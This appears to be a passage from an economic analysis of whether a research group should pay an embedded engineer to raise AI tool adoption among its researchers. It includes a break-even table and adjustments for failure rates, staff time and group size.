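A rough calculation can help a group decide whether to hire an embedded engineer. Suppose 20 researchers cost $5 million a year in salaries and overheads and, as in the example group, half of them use the tool. Getting the others to use it would raise uplift from 1.25 to 1.5. The extra output would equal a quarter of what the group would produce without AI, or about $1.25 million a year. An engineer who costs $400,000, which would cover a salary near the advertised median plus overheads and a provider's margin, pays for themselves if the gain arrives about four months sooner.

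If an embedded engineer takes three months to produce a gain, the time saved depends on how long the group would have taken alone.

| Time the group would have needed alone | Gain brought forward by | Value of that | After paying the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 months | $0 | −$400,000 |
| 6 months | 3 months | $310,000 | −$90,000 |
| 12 months | 9 months | $940,000 | +$540,000 |
| 24 months | 21 months | $2,190,000 | +$1,790,000 |

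The engineer breaks even if the group would have taken just under seven months to achieve the gain alone. Nobody can observe how long it would have taken. Most of the social scientists in Anthropic's trial did not use AI for analysis even with free access to a coding agent, which suggests that groups left alone can easily take more than a year. But making ChatGPT switch to its thinking mode automatically had more effect than a year of users' learning. If the next release includes a similar change for the group's main task, the engineer will have brought the gain forward by only a few months.

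The calculation also favours the engineer in several ways. The group could get the same extra output by hiring four researchers, who would use AI as well as the present ones do, for a total of $1 million a year. That raises the time the engineer must save from 3.8 months to 4.8. Some engagements also fail, and even at the MIT report's optimistic success rate of two in three, it rises to 7.2 months. If every researcher spends two hours a week for three months explaining the work and trying out the tool, that adds about $62,500 in salaries and raises the required saving to 8.3 months. Because the engineer also needs three months, the engagement is worth its cost only if the group would expect to take at least 11 months alone. That threshold is higher still if the group's experiments cannot keep up with the extra analyses.

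The engineer also has to be worth the extra cost over cheaper ways of getting the same gain. A clear instruction from the head of the group and a few afternoons with colleagues who already use the tool might achieve much of it for less than $50,000. The engineer is easier to justify when there is a technical obstacle, such as data the tool cannot access, or when the aim is to improve on what current users already do with the tool.

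The size of the group matters as much as the length of the delay. For a group of five researchers with the same costs per head, the gain is worth about $310,000 a year, and the engineer would have to bring it forward by more than 15 months to cover the cost of the work. If four such groups share one engineer, this falls back to about four months, provided their data and methods are similar enough for most of the work to serve all of them. A university that already employs research software engineers could arrange this without a vendor by assigning one of them to four neighbouring laboratories for a year.
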